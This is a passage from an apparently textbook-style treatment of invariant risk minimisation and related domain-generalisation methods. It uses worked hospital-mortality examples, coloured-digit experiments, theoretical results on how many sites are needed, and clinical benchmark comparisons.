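The number of subsets is a bigger obstacle, because p inputs have 2ᵖ of them. The 14 inputs that Singh and colleagues used to predict deaths in intensive care have 16,384 subsets, and 30 inputs have more than a billion. Peters and colleagues suggest limiting the size of the sets, or first discarding inputs that do not help to predict the outcome. But in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) proved that even with two sites and linear models, deciding whether any non-empty invariant set exists is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can always answer correctly in time that grows only polynomially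 with the number of inputs. This limit applies to the worst case, and the same paper offers a faster method for data with helpful structure.

Even a fast search over subsets of variables would not help with images. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2021) explain in *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* that if every observed variable mixes causes of the outcome with its effects, no subset of the variables isolates the causes. A pixel in a chest X-ray, for example, depends on both the patient's lungs and the machine.

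### Representations and the two-level problem

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed to learn new variables from the inputs instead of choosing among the inputs themselves. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) splits a model into two parts:

- **Φ**, the representation, turns a patient's raw data X into features. In a neural network it can be every layer except the last.
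- **w**, the classifier, turns those features into a prediction. The complete model is w∘Φ, which means "apply Φ, then w".

"Risk" in the method's name means a model's average error, not a patient's chance of dying. Rₑ(f) is the risk of model f at site e, measured by a loss such as squared error. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), chooses the model with the lowest total risk over the training sites, Σₑ Rₑ(f).

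A representation is invariant if one and the same classifier is optimal on top of it at every training site. For squared error and for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the optimal classifier predicts the average outcome given the features. The condition is therefore the same as requiring, for any features h that occur at both of two sites e and f,

Eₑ[Y | Φ(X) = h] = E_f[Y | Φ(X) = h]

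This condition is weaker than the one in invariant causal prediction, because only the average has to match and one site's outcomes may be noisier than another's. For a yes-or-no outcome such as death, the two conditions are the same because the average is the probability.

In the three-hospital example, a representation that keeps the test order is not invariant, because the best classifier built on it predicts 34% or 11% at hospital A, depending on the order, but 19% for everyone at hospital B. Dropping the order makes the representation invariant, because the best prediction is then 19% for everyone at both hospitals.

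Invariance is not enough by itself, since a model that ignores all its inputs can be invariant and useless. IRM therefore looks for the most accurate invariant model:

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to: at every training site e, no other classifier v gives a lower Rₑ(v∘Φ)

The constraint turns ordinary training into a two-level problem, because checking whether a representation is allowed means solving a separate training problem at each site. A neural network's representation changes at every training step, so those inner problems would have to be solved again each time.

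### IRMv1

Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the constraint with a penalty that is easy to compute. A natural penalty would be the distance between the shared classifier w and the best classifier at each site, but they showed that this distance can be discontinuous. Suppose the representation keeps a trace of an unstable feature, scaled down almost to zero. The best classifier at a site can undo the scaling by giving that feature a very large weight, so the penalty stays large until the feature disappears, then drops suddenly.

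Their solution starts from the fact that Φ and w are partly interchangeable. Doubling every feature and halving the classifier's weights leaves the predictions unchanged. One can therefore fix the classifier at w = 1 and make Φ do all the work, so that Φ(X) is itself the prediction (or, for cross-entropy, the score from which a standard formula computes the probability). The practical version, IRMv1, is

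minimise Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · gₑ² ] over Φ,

where gₑ is the derivative of Rₑ(w · Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1

In w · Φ, w multiplies every prediction, so gₑ measures how the error at site e would change if all the predictions were scaled up slightly. A negative gₑ means that scaling them up slightly would reduce the error, and a positive gₑ means that scaling them down slightly would. For convex losses, which include squared error and cross-entropy, a slope of zero at w = 1 means that the error is already at its minimum with respect to w, so no rescaling could improve the predictions at that site. Squaring gₑ makes both positive and negative slopes count.

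The weight λ sets how much invariance matters relative to accuracy. At λ = 0, IRMv1 is ordinary training. As λ grows, IRMv1 more heavily penalises predictors that would need different rescaling at different sites.

A zero gradient is a weaker condition than the original constraint. It means that no other multiple of Φ does better than the classifier, but some other function of Φ might still do better at one of the sites. Arjovsky and colleagues left open how much this difference matters, and later work found cases where it matters a great deal.

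### The penalty at hospitals A and B

In an example with 1,000 patients from A and 1,000 from B, 840 have a test order, of whom 115 + 95 = 210 died, and 1,160 have none, of whom 75 + 95 = 170 died. A model trained on the pooled data with squared error therefore predicts a 25% risk of death with an order and 14.7% without.

For squared error, the gradient at site e is

gₑ = 2 · (Eₑ[Φ²] − Eₑ[Φ · Y])

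where Y is 1 for a patient who died and 0 for one who survived. At A, 34% of patients have an order, 11.5% have an order and die, and 7.5% die without one:

- E[Φ²] = 0.34 × 0.25² + 0.66 × 0.147² = 0.0354
- E[Φ · Y] = 0.115 × 0.25 + 0.075 × 0.147 = 0.0397
- g = 2 × (0.0354 − 0.0397) = −0.0086

At B, half of the patients have an order, and 9.5% of all patients fall into each group of deaths:

- E[Φ²] = 0.5 × 0.25² + 0.5 × 0.147² = 0.0420
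- E[Φ · Y] = 0.095 × 0.25 + 0.095 × 0.147 = 0.0377
- g = 2 × (0.0420 − 0.0377) = +0.0086

The best multiplier for the predictions at a site is E[Φ · Y] / E[Φ²]. Predictions should be 12% higher at hospital A and 10% lower at hospital B. The two hospitals' gradients cancel exactly because the pooled model minimises the total error, so no common rescaling can improve it. Squaring the gradients before adding them prevents this cancellation, so the sum captures the difference between the hospitals.

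Predicting 19% for everyone gives a gradient of zero at both hospitals. The only other prediction rule that does so is 0% for everyone, which has a much larger error. The 19% rule has a total squared error of 0.3078 over the two hospitals, against 0.3026 for the pooled model. Its error is 0.0052 higher, but it avoids the pooled model's penalty of λ × 2 × 0.0086², or about 0.00015λ. Its error plus penalty is therefore lower than the pooled model's once λ exceeds about 0.0052 / 0.00015 = 35.

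At λ = 35, however, the rule with the lowest IRMv1 total is a compromise between the two, which predicts 22.2% with an order and 17.1% without. The table shows how all three rules perform at hospital C, which supplied no training data and where an order is a sign of lower risk.

| Rule | With an order | Without | Squared error at A | At B | At C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled training | 25% | 14.7% | 0.146 | 0.157 | 0.162 |
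| IRMv1, λ = 35 | 22.2% | 17.1% | 0.149 | 0.155 | 0.157 |
| Constant | 19% | 19% | 0.154 | 0.154 | 0.154 |

The pooled model is the worst of the three at C. It predicts a 25% risk of death for patients of whom 14% die, and a 14.7% risk for patients of whom 24% die. The constant has a slightly higher error than a model trained at C would have (0.151), but its error is the same at all three hospitals.

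The results look worse when measured by AUROC. The pooled model and the compromise both score 0.42 at C, because both rank every patient with an order above every patient without one. Even at λ = 1,000, where the predictions are about 19.3% and 18.9%, the AUROC is unchanged. It reaches 0.50 only at the constant, and a model that gives everyone the same risk cannot help a doctor decide whom to treat first. IRM has removed the misleading signal without adding a useful one. The constant is also correct at C only because the death rate there happens to be 19% too.

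If the hospitals recorded frailty, the best model based on it would have a zero gradient at every hospital and a squared error of 0.135. Both IRM and pooled training would choose that model. IRM can improve on pooled training only when an unstable input makes predictions more accurate at the training sites.

### Coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues built such a case from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They labelled the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped a random quarter of the labels. A digit's shape therefore predicts its label correctly at most 75% of the time. They also coloured each image red or green. The colour matched the label for 80% of the images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but for only 10% in the test environment.

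The wrong labels are essential because they make colour a better predictor than shape in both training environments, much as the test order helps to predict death in the pooled data from A and B. If every label were correct, a network could classify every image by shape and would gain nothing from using colour. The table gives the accuracy of small neural networks.

| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
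| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible from shape alone | 75% | 75% |

Ordinary training produced a network that relied mostly on colour and did far worse than guessing when the link between colour and label was reversed. The IRMv1 network's training accuracy was about 17 percentage points lower, but its accuracy on the reversed data was within about 6 points of that of a network trained on images without colour. The training data showed that colour was unreliable only through a difference between the two environments, since colour matched the label 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other.

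In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) reduced the experiment to two binary inputs, shape and colour, so that they could calculate the answers exactly. They coded the labels as +1 and −1. With squared error, pooled training predicts +0.89 when shape and colour both indicate +1. When shape indicates +1 and colour indicates −1, it predicts −0.31, following colour rather than shape. IRM uses shape alone and predicts +0.5 or −0.5, the average label for that shape (0.75 − 0.25 in magnitude). When the colours are reversed, the pooled model is wrong 90% of the time. Its loss is 0.985, compared with 0.375 for IRM and 0.5 for always predicting zero.

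The neural-network result depends on how the researchers chose their settings, including λ. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger and colleagues, 2020) reports that the settings were tuned on the test environment, which is impossible for a hospital that has supplied no data. The paper also gives scores on coloured digits from DomainBed, a benchmark for domain generalisation, with settings chosen on held-out data from the training environments. Ordinary training scored 52.0% and IRM 51.8%, so IRM had no advantage there. These scores are averages over several choices of test environment, so they are not comparable with the 66.9% above.

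In the hospital example, an analyst who chose λ by measuring error on new patients from A and B would choose λ = 0, because the pooled model has the lowest total error at those hospitals. A larger λ helps only at a hospital like C.

### Related methods

Several other methods train on separate sites and differ in what they compare across those sites. Experiments on hospital data often test these methods alongside IRM.

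GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) minimises the error of the worst group in the training data, maxₑ Rₑ(f), instead of the total error. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, defined the groups by combinations of label and suspected shortcut, but they can also be hospitals. The method does not require the groups' errors to be equal. With A and B as the groups, it would also predict 19% for everyone, because no rule has a lower error at B. But if B were a hospital where the order predicted death weakly, GroupDRO would still use the order, since that would reduce the error at both hospitals. It limits the error on any mixture of the training sites, but hospital C is not such a mixture.

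VREx (variance risk extrapolation), which Krueger and colleagues introduced, equalises the errors themselves. It minimises

Σₑ Rₑ(f) + β · Var(R₁, …, Rₘ)

where m is the number of training sites and β plays the part of λ. The reasoning is that if the error barely changes between the training sites, it should also change little when the differences between sites become larger. The weakness of this approach is that some hospitals' patients are simply harder to predict. VREx cannot distinguish that from reliance on a shortcut, and may equalise the errors by making predictions worse where the patients are easy.

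CORAL (correlation alignment) equalises the distribution of the features across sites without using the outcome. *Deep CORAL* (Sun and Saenko, 2016) adds a penalty proportional to the squared distance between two covariance matrices, which describe how the network's features vary and vary together at each site. Sun and Saenko designed it to adapt a model to one new site with unlabelled data, and domain generalisation applies it to pairs of training sites. In the hospital example the penalty would be small, because the variance of the test order is similar at the two hospitals (0.22 at A and 0.25 at B), even though the order has a completely different relationship with death at each.

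*Fishr* (Ramé, Dancette and Cord, 2021) does take the outcome into account. It uses each patient's gradient, which is how much a small change in each of the network's weights would alter the error for that patient. The method calculates the variance of these gradients within each site and penalises differences between the sites' variances. Ramé and colleagues show that this also brings the sites' errors closer together, as VREx does, and makes the error respond similarly at each site when the weights change. To save time, they usually apply the penalty only to the network's last layer.

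IRM games keep IRM's target, a classifier that is optimal at every site, but drop the gradient penalty. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) gives each site its own classifier and uses their average to make predictions. The algorithm cycles through the sites, adjusting each site's classifier to reduce the average classifier's error at that site. Training aims for a Nash equilibrium, where no site's error would fall if only its own classifier changed. Since changing one classifier is enough to move the average anywhere, the average at equilibrium must already be optimal for every site, which is IRM's definition of invariance. Ahuja and colleagues proved that the equilibria and the invariant predictors are the same set, for both linear and nonlinear classifiers.

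## The assumptions of invariant risk minimisation

The argument for using IRM at a hospital that supplied no data has five premises:

1. Some features in the records have the same relationship with the outcome at every hospital.
2. The training hospitals differ enough to expose the features that do not.
3. The penalty rejects the unstable features and keeps the stable ones.
4. It does so with the number of patients available, and developers can set its weight λ without data from the new hospital.
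5. The relationships that held in training also hold at the new hospital.

The conclusion depends on all five assumptions. Critics have challenged each one, sometimes with theorems, but most of these theorems cover a narrower case than a hospital's.

### Do the records contain a stable feature?

With test orders as the only input, hospitals A and B share just one invariant rule, the constant 19%, which cannot rank patients. Even this rule is invariant only because the two hospitals happen to have the same average risk. If the training hospitals are instead A and the hospital with A's ordering rule but twice as many frail patients, no rule based on test orders is optimal at both, not even a constant, so IRM has no solution. IRMv1 still has one because it only requires a zero gradient. Under squared error, exactly two rules have a zero gradient at both hospitals. One predicts 0% for everyone.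 The other predicts 9.9% for patients without an order and −0.8% for patients with one. The second has a slightly lower error, so it minimises IRMv1 as λ grows without limit. It ranks patients backwards at both training hospitals, where patients with an order are at higher risk.

The problem is that frailty varies and nobody records it. In *Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization*, Bellot and van der Schaar (2022) argue that the case for invariant solutions holds only if the data include every input and every cause of the outcome that may change at the new site. The usual justification covers changes in recorded inputs, such as an older population, but not shifts in a hidden cause. They add that when a hidden cause shifts, a causal model may predict worse than a model trained on pooled data, which uses whatever information the data contain about that cause.

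A stable feature can, however, be a function of the recorded data rather than a single column in the database. The linear theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues covers data that mix stable and unstable variables, provided that some function of the inputs recovers the stable part. For example, a model might recover frailty from nursing notes, a record of falls and a low albumin level. They also simulated eight settings, four of them with a hidden confounder, and IRM estimated the weights more accurately than pooled training or invariant causal prediction in all eight. But the inputs always contained the causal variables, though sometimes scrambled. The test order is a harder case, because it is only a rough sign of the one variable that matters. It is more plausible that the inputs can recover the stable part when they are images or full records than when they are a dozen measurements.

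### How many hospitals, and how different?

Splitting one hospital's patients at random into two "sites" does not help IRM, because both halves reflect the same ordering habits. A second hospital with A's ordering rule and A's share of frail patients would not help either. The risks would be 34% and 11% at both hospitals, so IRM would treat the order as a stable predictor.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out how many sites IRM needs under a simple model. The outcome has two values, equally common at every site. Each feature follows a bell curve centred on +μ for patients with one outcome and −μ for patients with the other. For stable features μ is the same everywhere, and for the dₑ unstable features it depends on the site. The number of patients per site is unlimited, so only the number of sites, E, matters. When the data are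 a linear mixture of the features and the representation is linear too, they proved two results:

- If E > dₑ, every non-trivial predictor that satisfies IRM's constraint uses stable features only, apart from degenerate coincidences.
- If E ≤ dₑ and the sites' centres are linearly independent, some predictor satisfies the constraint, uses unstable features and has a lower error than the best stable predictor. IRM therefore prefers it.

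An invented example with two unstable signals shows why. Suppose that, among patients with the same outcome, the signals are independent and each has variance 1. The table gives each signal's mean among patients who die, and the mean among survivors has the opposite sign.

| | First signal | Second signal | Sum of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training hospital 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Training hospital 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
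| New hospital | −1.5 | 0.5 | −1.0 |

The best coefficient for turning such a signal into log-odds of death is twice its centre divided by its variance. For each signal alone, this coefficient is 3 at one training hospital and 1 at the other, so neither signal is stable. The sum has variance 2, and its best coefficient is 2 × 2.0 / 2 = 2 at both hospitals. IRM would therefore accept the sum, even though a high sum predicts survival at the new hospital. In general, a mixture of dₑ signals has dₑ adjustable weights, and each training hospital imposes one condition on those weights, so IRM rules out all the unstable mixtures only when hospitals outnumber signals.

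The number of hospitals required soon becomes large. Singh and colleagues trained models with 14 inputs to predict death in intensive care. If two inputs were stable and 12 were not, IRM would need 13 hospitals by this result. The earlier theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues requires roughly d − r + d/r hospitals for d inputs and a representation with r independent dimensions, which is about 19 when d = 14 and r = 2. A network that reads X-rays may pick up thousands of unstable features.

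Arjovsky and colleagues think their theorem is pessimistic because two environments were often sufficient in their experiments. But their coloured digits contain only one unstable feature, the colour, so the linear threshold is also two environments.

Methods that choose among recorded variables, without mixing them, can work with fewer sites. Gu and colleagues describe the minimal condition: for every set of inputs that includes a misleading variable, the best regression coefficients must differ between at least two sites. Two hospitals can satisfy this however many inputs there are. The two in the table do, because a regression on both signals would weight them 3 to 1 at one hospital and 1 to 3 at the other. However, searching through the subsets of variables is NP-hard in the worst case. Gu and colleagues' faster method adds a penalty to pooled regression that is larger for inputs that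 make predictions vary more between sites. It provably finds the right inputs with little computation only if the variables have a simple enough underlying structure.

Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) proved a different kind of guarantee in *Iterative Feature Matching*. Their algorithm divides the training sites into small groups. Using one group, it finds the largest set of feature combinations whose variances and covariances, among patients with the same outcome, match across the group's sites. It discards the rest and repeats this with the next group. Each round removes a constant fraction of the unstable dimensions, so the number of sites needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of unstable dimensions. They also proved that, under the same assumptions, both pooled training and IRM can fail even when there are as many sites as unstable dimensions.

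Those assumptions are hard for hospitals to meet. The stable features must have the same distribution at every site among patients who die, and likewise among patients who survive. A hospital that admits sicker patients would violate this even if the biology were identical. The covariances of the unstable features must contain random variation that differs by site. The algorithm also requires unlimited patients, and the number of stable dimensions must be known in advance.

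Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, do not rely on invariant features. They assume that the training hospitals are a random sample from a population of hospitals, that the new hospital comes from the same population, and that at least one candidate model has an acceptable error at every hospital in it. Their algorithm chooses the model with the lowest error at its worst training hospital. The number of training hospitals it needs depends on the size of the largest group of hospitals that the candidate models can "shatter", which means that however the group is divided in two, some model does well on one part and badly on the other. For models with VC dimension d, a measure of complexity, that group has at most on the order of d · log(1/α) members, where α is the margin between the best model's error and the target. If the hospitals are all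 similar enough, the group has only one member.

This guarantee limits the share of hospitals at which the model fails, as well as the average error. An average error of 25% could mean that a model is perfect at three-quarters of hospitals and always wrong at the rest. But the hospitals that join a research consortium are rarely a random sample. They tend to be large and academic, so the proof does not cover a small rural hospital that adopts their model.

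More patients from the same hospital cannot replace data from a different hospital. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) reports a simulation that added up to five sites, one at a time. The paper's method found the stable inputs more often as sites were added, and the improvement was larger than the extra data could explain. A regression on the pooled data improved little.

### Unstable rules that escape the penalty

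Even many hospitals may not be enough for invariant risk minimisation to work when the model is flexible. Rosenfeld and colleagues also studied non-linear representations, and constructed a model that has an IRMv1 penalty close to zero but still relies on unstable features in most new hospitals.

The unstable features of a hospital's patients can be pictured as two clouds of points, each around its own centre, with a ball around each cloud big enough to hold nearly all its patients. The model uses only stable features inside the balls and all features outside them, as pooled training would. Almost no training patients lie outside, so the penalty is close to zero. With 100 unstable features of variance 1, and balls whose radius is 1.4 times a typical patient's distance from the centre, at most about four training patients in a million fall outside. If a new hospital's practices put its clouds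 somewhere else, nearly all its patients fall outside the balls and the model behaves like the pooled one. If the unstable features' link with the outcome is also strongly reversed there, the model is wrong about almost everyone.

A network would have to recognise the training hospitals to behave like this. Zech and colleagues found that networks can do so almost perfectly from the X-ray alone.

The theorem proves that such a model exists and scores well, but not that training would find it. Kamath and colleagues note that the construction needs sites that barely overlap, so that a model can memorise each one. With more overlap, a model cannot treat patients like those at hospital A as a separate case. Rosenfeld and colleagues reply, in effect, that if the training sites cover the whole range of practice, pooled training should do about as well as IRM, which would then not be needed.

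Kamath and colleagues found a failure that occurs without clouds or high dimensions. In their two-signal version of the coloured digits, shape now matches the label in 90% of cases at every site, while colour matches it in 80% at one training site and 75% at the other. The table gives the predictions when shape indicates +1, followed by the losses. The last column gives the loss when colour matches the label in only 10% of cases.

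| Method | Prediction if colour agrees | If colour disagrees | Loss, site 1 | Loss, site 2 | Loss, colour reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM as defined | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, λ → ∞ | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

IRM as defined does not use colour. IRMv1 depends on colour more than pooled training does, and its loss is the highest of the three when colour is reversed.

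This happens because the gradient adds up errors that can cancel. When the two signals agree on +1, the average label is 0.946 at the first site and 0.929 at the second, so a prediction of 0.956 is too high at both. When they disagree, the averages are 0.385 and 0.5, so a prediction of 0.294 is too low at both. Weighted by frequency and by the size of the prediction, the two errors add up to zero at each site, so rescaling the predictions would not help, although a better rule exists.

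Adding more sites of this kind does not solve the problem. For any fixed rule, the gradient is linear in how often colour matches the label, so a rule with zero gradient at two such sites has zero gradient at all of them. Kamath and colleagues calculate that IRMv1 would switch to the rule that ignores colour only if colour matched the label, on average across the training sites, between about 29% and 71% of the time. When they trained networks on images with these settings, IRMv1 did about as badly as pooled training rather than worse, presumably because the networks did not reach the exact optimum.

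This objection applies to IRMv1 but not to the original definition. Arjovsky and colleagues had already suggested that requiring optimality among a richer set of classifiers would exclude more false solutions, and IRM games allow non-linear classifiers. However, using a richer set makes training harder.

### Patients per hospital and the choice of λ

Real data are never exactly invariant. Suppose A and B each supply 1,000 patients and both have a true death rate of 19%. The chance that they record the same number of deaths is about 2%, so even the constant rule would usually fail an exact test. Kamath and colleagues changed the frequencies at three simulated sites by at most half a percentage point, as sampling might, and the strict version of IRMv1 went from finding a useful rule to predicting zero for everyone. They suggest increasing λ only as the number of patients grows.

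In the hospital example, the constant 19% rule has a true gradient of zero, but its estimate from n patients has a standard error of about 0.149 / √n. At 300 patients per hospital, this is 0.0086, as large as the pooled model's true gradient at A and B. An analyst with so few patients could not tell the stable 19% rule from the unstable pooled model by their penalties.

Merging small, similar hospitals reduces this noise, but it also removes comparisons. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) recommends merging when samples are too small, but warns that fewer environments tend to leave more sets of inputs that look invariant. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) proves that, with suitable environments, the direct causes are the unique minimal invariant set, though larger sets can be invariant too. To find the direct causes in finite data, an analyst needs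 an estimation error smaller than the margin between invariant and non-invariant sets. Two hospitals with almost the same testing habits would need very large samples.

The penalty also has no effect when a large network fits every training patient exactly, because the squared error and its gradient are then zero at every hospital, whatever features the network uses. *Malign Overfitting* (Wald, Yona and colleagues, 2022) proves that, even in very simple settings, a classifier that fits the training data perfectly, with any margin, does not have the invariance that such penalties aim for. It also gives an algorithm that succeeds in the same settings by stopping short of a perfect fit.

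Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, found that under covariate shift IRM and pooled training reach the same solution with similar amounts of data. When the shift involves confounders or effects of the outcome, pooled training stays biased however much data it has, but IRM provably comes close to the desired solution with a finite sample if polynomial equations generate the data. This supports the original motivation for IRM, but the proof does not cover cases where a hidden cause leaves no stable feature in the records.

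*How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (Zheng, 2026) proposes that the number of patients needed per hospital is a/E + b, where E is the number of hospitals, and a and b depend on the desired accuracy and the model's complexity. More hospitals reduce the requirement, but never below b. The proof has a gap that matters for IRM. It assumes that one pooled model fits the training data at least as well as separate best models for each hospital would. That is false if, for example, a sign indicates disease at one hospital and health at another, so the formula is safe only for hospitals that share a best model. Both this paper's bound and the bound for regularised training in *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* (Zheng, 2026) also contain a term for the difference between the training hospitals and the new one, which more training data does not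 reduce.

Kamath and colleagues also knew of no principled method for choosing λ, and choosing it by error on new patients from the training hospitals favours λ = 0. Another option is to leave out one hospital at a time, train on the rest and measure the error at the one left out. With A, B and C all available, this procedure would favour a large λ, because the constant would beat pooled training at each hospital left out. The procedure needs at least three hospitals, because IRM needs at least two to compare during training. It works only if the next hospital differs from the others in the same ways that they differ from one another. Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, recommend using the procedure to tune ordinary regularised training, without an invariance penalty. They argue that the success of most domain generalisation methods depends on how well each method balances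 fit against complexity.

### Does the new hospital share the invariance?

Developers without data from the new hospital have to assume that something stays the same there, and *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) describes domain generalisation methods as differing in what they assume. Arjovsky and colleagues assume for IRM that the average outcome, given its direct causes, is the same at the new site. Their theory therefore does not cover a hospital that sends pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care if the other hospitals treat them on the ward, unless the model's inputs include the treatment.

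A feature can be invariant across the training hospitals and still violate this assumption. Suppose the records at A and B contain a frailty score that is positive for 80% of frail patients and 10% of the others. Frail patients make up 30% of both populations, so at both hospitals the risk of death is 33% after a positive score and 13% after a negative one. IRM would rightly keep the score and drop the test order. At a third hospital, where 60% of patients are frail and staff use the score in the same way, the risks are 38% and 17.5%, because more of the patients with either result are frail. The score is invariant only across hospitals with the same share of frail patients, which data from A and B could not show because their shares were equal.

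Kamath and colleagues asked when invariance at some sites guarantees invariance at all sites. They treated sites as members of a family described by one or more numbers, such as the share of patients who get a test. Invariance may not extend to the whole family even if the data change continuously with those numbers. In their counterexample, a relationship holds at infinitely many training sites but fails elsewhere. But if the changes are analytic, meaning roughly that one smooth formula governs the whole range, and the inputs and outcome take finitely many values, then almost any two distinct sites are enough to guarantee it. This result is for the full definition of IRM, and their proof for the zero-gradient version requires a continuous range of training sites. The analytic condition does not hold when a testing policy switches on at one hospital and not another.

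More than one predictor can satisfy the same invariance, so invariance alone does not determine which to use. Kamath and colleagues built an example with two invariant predictors. One has a loss of 0.47 at every site. The other has a lower loss at all the training sites, but its loss rises to 0.50 at the far end of the range. IRM selects the second because it uses only the training losses. The difference is small in this example, but the definition of IRM does not limit how large it can be.

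The new hospital's patients must also resemble some of the training patients. Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, assume that the training sites together cover every value of the causal features. A model trained only on adults has no basis for predicting a child's risk, even if the same biological relationship holds at all ages. They also distinguish sufficient conditions for successful generalisation from necessary ones. Nobody can verify the sufficient conditions with only a few sites, and penalties that push a model towards them can worsen generalisation by discarding information about the stable features, which any successful model must retain.

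### A checklist for a hospital consortium

A consortium can check much of this before relying on IRM.

1. List the causes of the outcome that staff do not record and that probably vary between hospitals. For each one, name the recorded data that could reveal it. If there are none, IRM may leave little more than a constant.
2. Count practices as well as hospitals. Ten hospitals that share one testing protocol provide a single environment for studying it.
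3. Predict the outcome from the inputs that clinicians consider stable, then add the hospital's identity as an input. If predictions for new patients improve, those inputs do not capture everything that varies.
4. Train a classifier to name the hospital from the inputs. If it is nearly always right, the hospitals barely overlap, and a flexible model could learn a separate rule for each.
5. Resample the patients to estimate the standard error of each hospital's gradient. If it is about as large as the gradient itself, the penalty is mostly noise.
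6. Choose λ by leaving out whole hospitals, and include pooled training and a constant prediction in the comparison. Reserve one further hospital for the final test.
7. Group patients by predicted risk and compare the observed outcome rates between hospitals within each group. This can expose rules like the one in the digits example, whose errors cancel in the gradient.
8. At the new hospital, compare treatment policies, outcome definitions and the range of patients with those in training. Then follow some local patients until their outcomes are known. With 1,000 patients in the frailty-score example, a death rate of about 28% would stand out clearly against the predicted 23%.

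## Invariance methods tested on hospital data

Unlike the coloured digits, hospital records may contain any number of unstable features, so invariance methods need to be tested on real patient data to see whether they help in practice. A fair experiment keeps the test hospital's data out of both training and tuning. It also needs a test hospital where pooled training reduces performance, because otherwise an invariance method has no loss to recover. Researchers usually check for this loss by comparing the pooled model with one trained at the test hospital.

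### Pneumonia on X-rays from Spain

In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) compared eight training methods, including ordinary pooled training (ERM). To detect pneumonia, they trained networks on 441,224 chest X-rays from Boston and Stanford and tested them on 99,934 from Alicante, Spain.

Each method has settings to choose, such as the learning rate and the penalty weight λ. Zhang and colleagues tried ten random combinations per method, kept the best one and repeated the procedure five times. They judged the combinations separately on held-out patients from Boston and Stanford and on X-rays from NIH, which were not otherwise used in training. The table gives the average AUROC in Spain.

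| Method | Tuned on the training sites | Tuned on NIH |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled training | 0.718 | 0.697 |
| IRM | 0.711 | 0.693 |
| VREx | 0.719 | 0.712 |
| GroupDRO | 0.725 | 0.730 |
| CORAL | 0.756 | 0.735 |
| Trained on Spanish images only | 0.841 | 0.841 |

Pooled training scored 0.123 below a local network, so the methods had a substantial loss to recover. IRM recovered none of it and CORAL about a third, but the evidence that CORAL beats pooled training is weak. Its lead of 0.038 is only about 1.6 standard errors, because the pooled networks' scores had a standard deviation of 0.053 over the five repeats. When the networks had to detect eight findings at once, CORAL scored 0.855 and pooled training 0.862. CORAL's pneumonia scores varied much less from run to run (a standard deviation of 0.007), which matters to a developer who will release only one network.

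Some methods made performance worse, including MLDG (meta-learning for domain generalisation), which trains a model to transfer to new sites by treating some of the training sites as if they were new. It scored 0.600 on pneumonia.

Results on pathology slides were worse. Zhang and colleagues cite the WILDS benchmark, which tested IRM and CORAL on Camelyon17, a collection of lymph node images used to train models to identify tumours. Both methods were more than 10 percentage points less accurate than pooled training.

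### A planted signal that reverses

Zhang and colleagues also ran an experiment that should have suited IRM. They used patients' first 48 hours of data from eICU, a database of intensive care stays at more than 200 US hospitals, to predict death in hospital. They added a false clue to each record in the form of a sometimes incorrect copy of the outcome. The copy was wrong for 0%, 10% and 20% of patients in the three training regions, but for 90% in the test region. It therefore predicted death better than any vital sign during training, but a model that relied on it would usually be wrong in the test region. They also set aside a fourth region for tuning, where the copy was wrong for half of patients.

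| Method | Tuned on the training regions | Tuned on the intermediate region |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled training | 0.305 | 0.678 |
| IRM | 0.347 | 0.733 |
| Pooled training, no false clue | 0.879 | 0.871 |

When tuned on the training regions, both methods ranked patients worse than chance. IRM's gain of 0.042 is small compared with the 0.57 that pooled training lost because of the false clue. The best of the eight methods reached only 0.400.

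Changing the tuning data helped far more than changing the method. The copy is uninformative in the intermediate region, so a network can score well there only by using the clinical measurements. Choosing settings by that score favours the runs that relied least on the copy, even when the training method does not discourage this reliance. Choosing settings this way improved the result of pooled training by 0.373 and that of IRM by 0.386.

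Tuning this way requires labelled data from such a region. Zhang and colleagues designed theirs to lie between the training and test regions. A consortium can set a hospital aside for tuning, but it cannot know whether that hospital lies between its members and the next hospital to use the model. The NIH data apparently did not lie between the training data and the Spanish X-rays, since tuning on the NIH data made pooled training and IRM perform slightly worse.

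IRM's advantage also depended on how often the copy was wrong in training. When it was wrong for 20% to 40% of patients, pooled training scored 0.694 and IRM 0.704. When it was wrong for 40% to 60%, pooled training scored 0.865 and IRM 0.862, because the copy was barely useful.

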